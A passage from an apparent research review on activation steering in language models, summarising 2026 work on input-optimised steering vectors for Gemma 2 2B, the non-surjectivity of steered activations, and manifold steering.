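The last condition is that the vector should come from activations that real inputs produce. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) started with a contrastive direction that makes a model answer in German. For each of 30 prompts, the method searched for a string of tokens that, when appended to the prompt, would make the model's activations match those under steering. Akar then recorded how each string changed the activations of Gemma 2 2B at four layers and used those changes as steering vectors. The average over all 30 prompts made the model answer in German 67% of the time at normal strength and 80% at double strength. Vectors from individual prompts, tested on the prompts they came from, produced German answers 50% of the time at normal strength and 63% at double strength.

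Averaging probably helped by cancelling what was peculiar to each string. The experiment shows that an input can produce a change in activations that works as a steering vector. But it doesn't provide independent evidence for the original direction, because the search was designed to imitate it. The strings also may not be anything a person would write, so the activations they produce may still be unusual.

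This condition can't require an exact match. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, under mild assumptions, a steered activation almost surely matches none that a prompt can produce. There are only countably many prompts, so they produce only countably many activations in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one of these will almost never land exactly on another. The theorem also covers contrastive directions, so it gives no reason to prefer them to trained vectors. The important question is how close a steered activation comes to natural ones, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work.

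The change that best imitates a model's own behaviour may be a different vector for each input. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares moving activations in a straight line with moving them along the curved surface on which natural activations lie. Moving along the surface produced outputs more like the model's ordinary ones, and the direction that follows a curved surface depends on the starting point.
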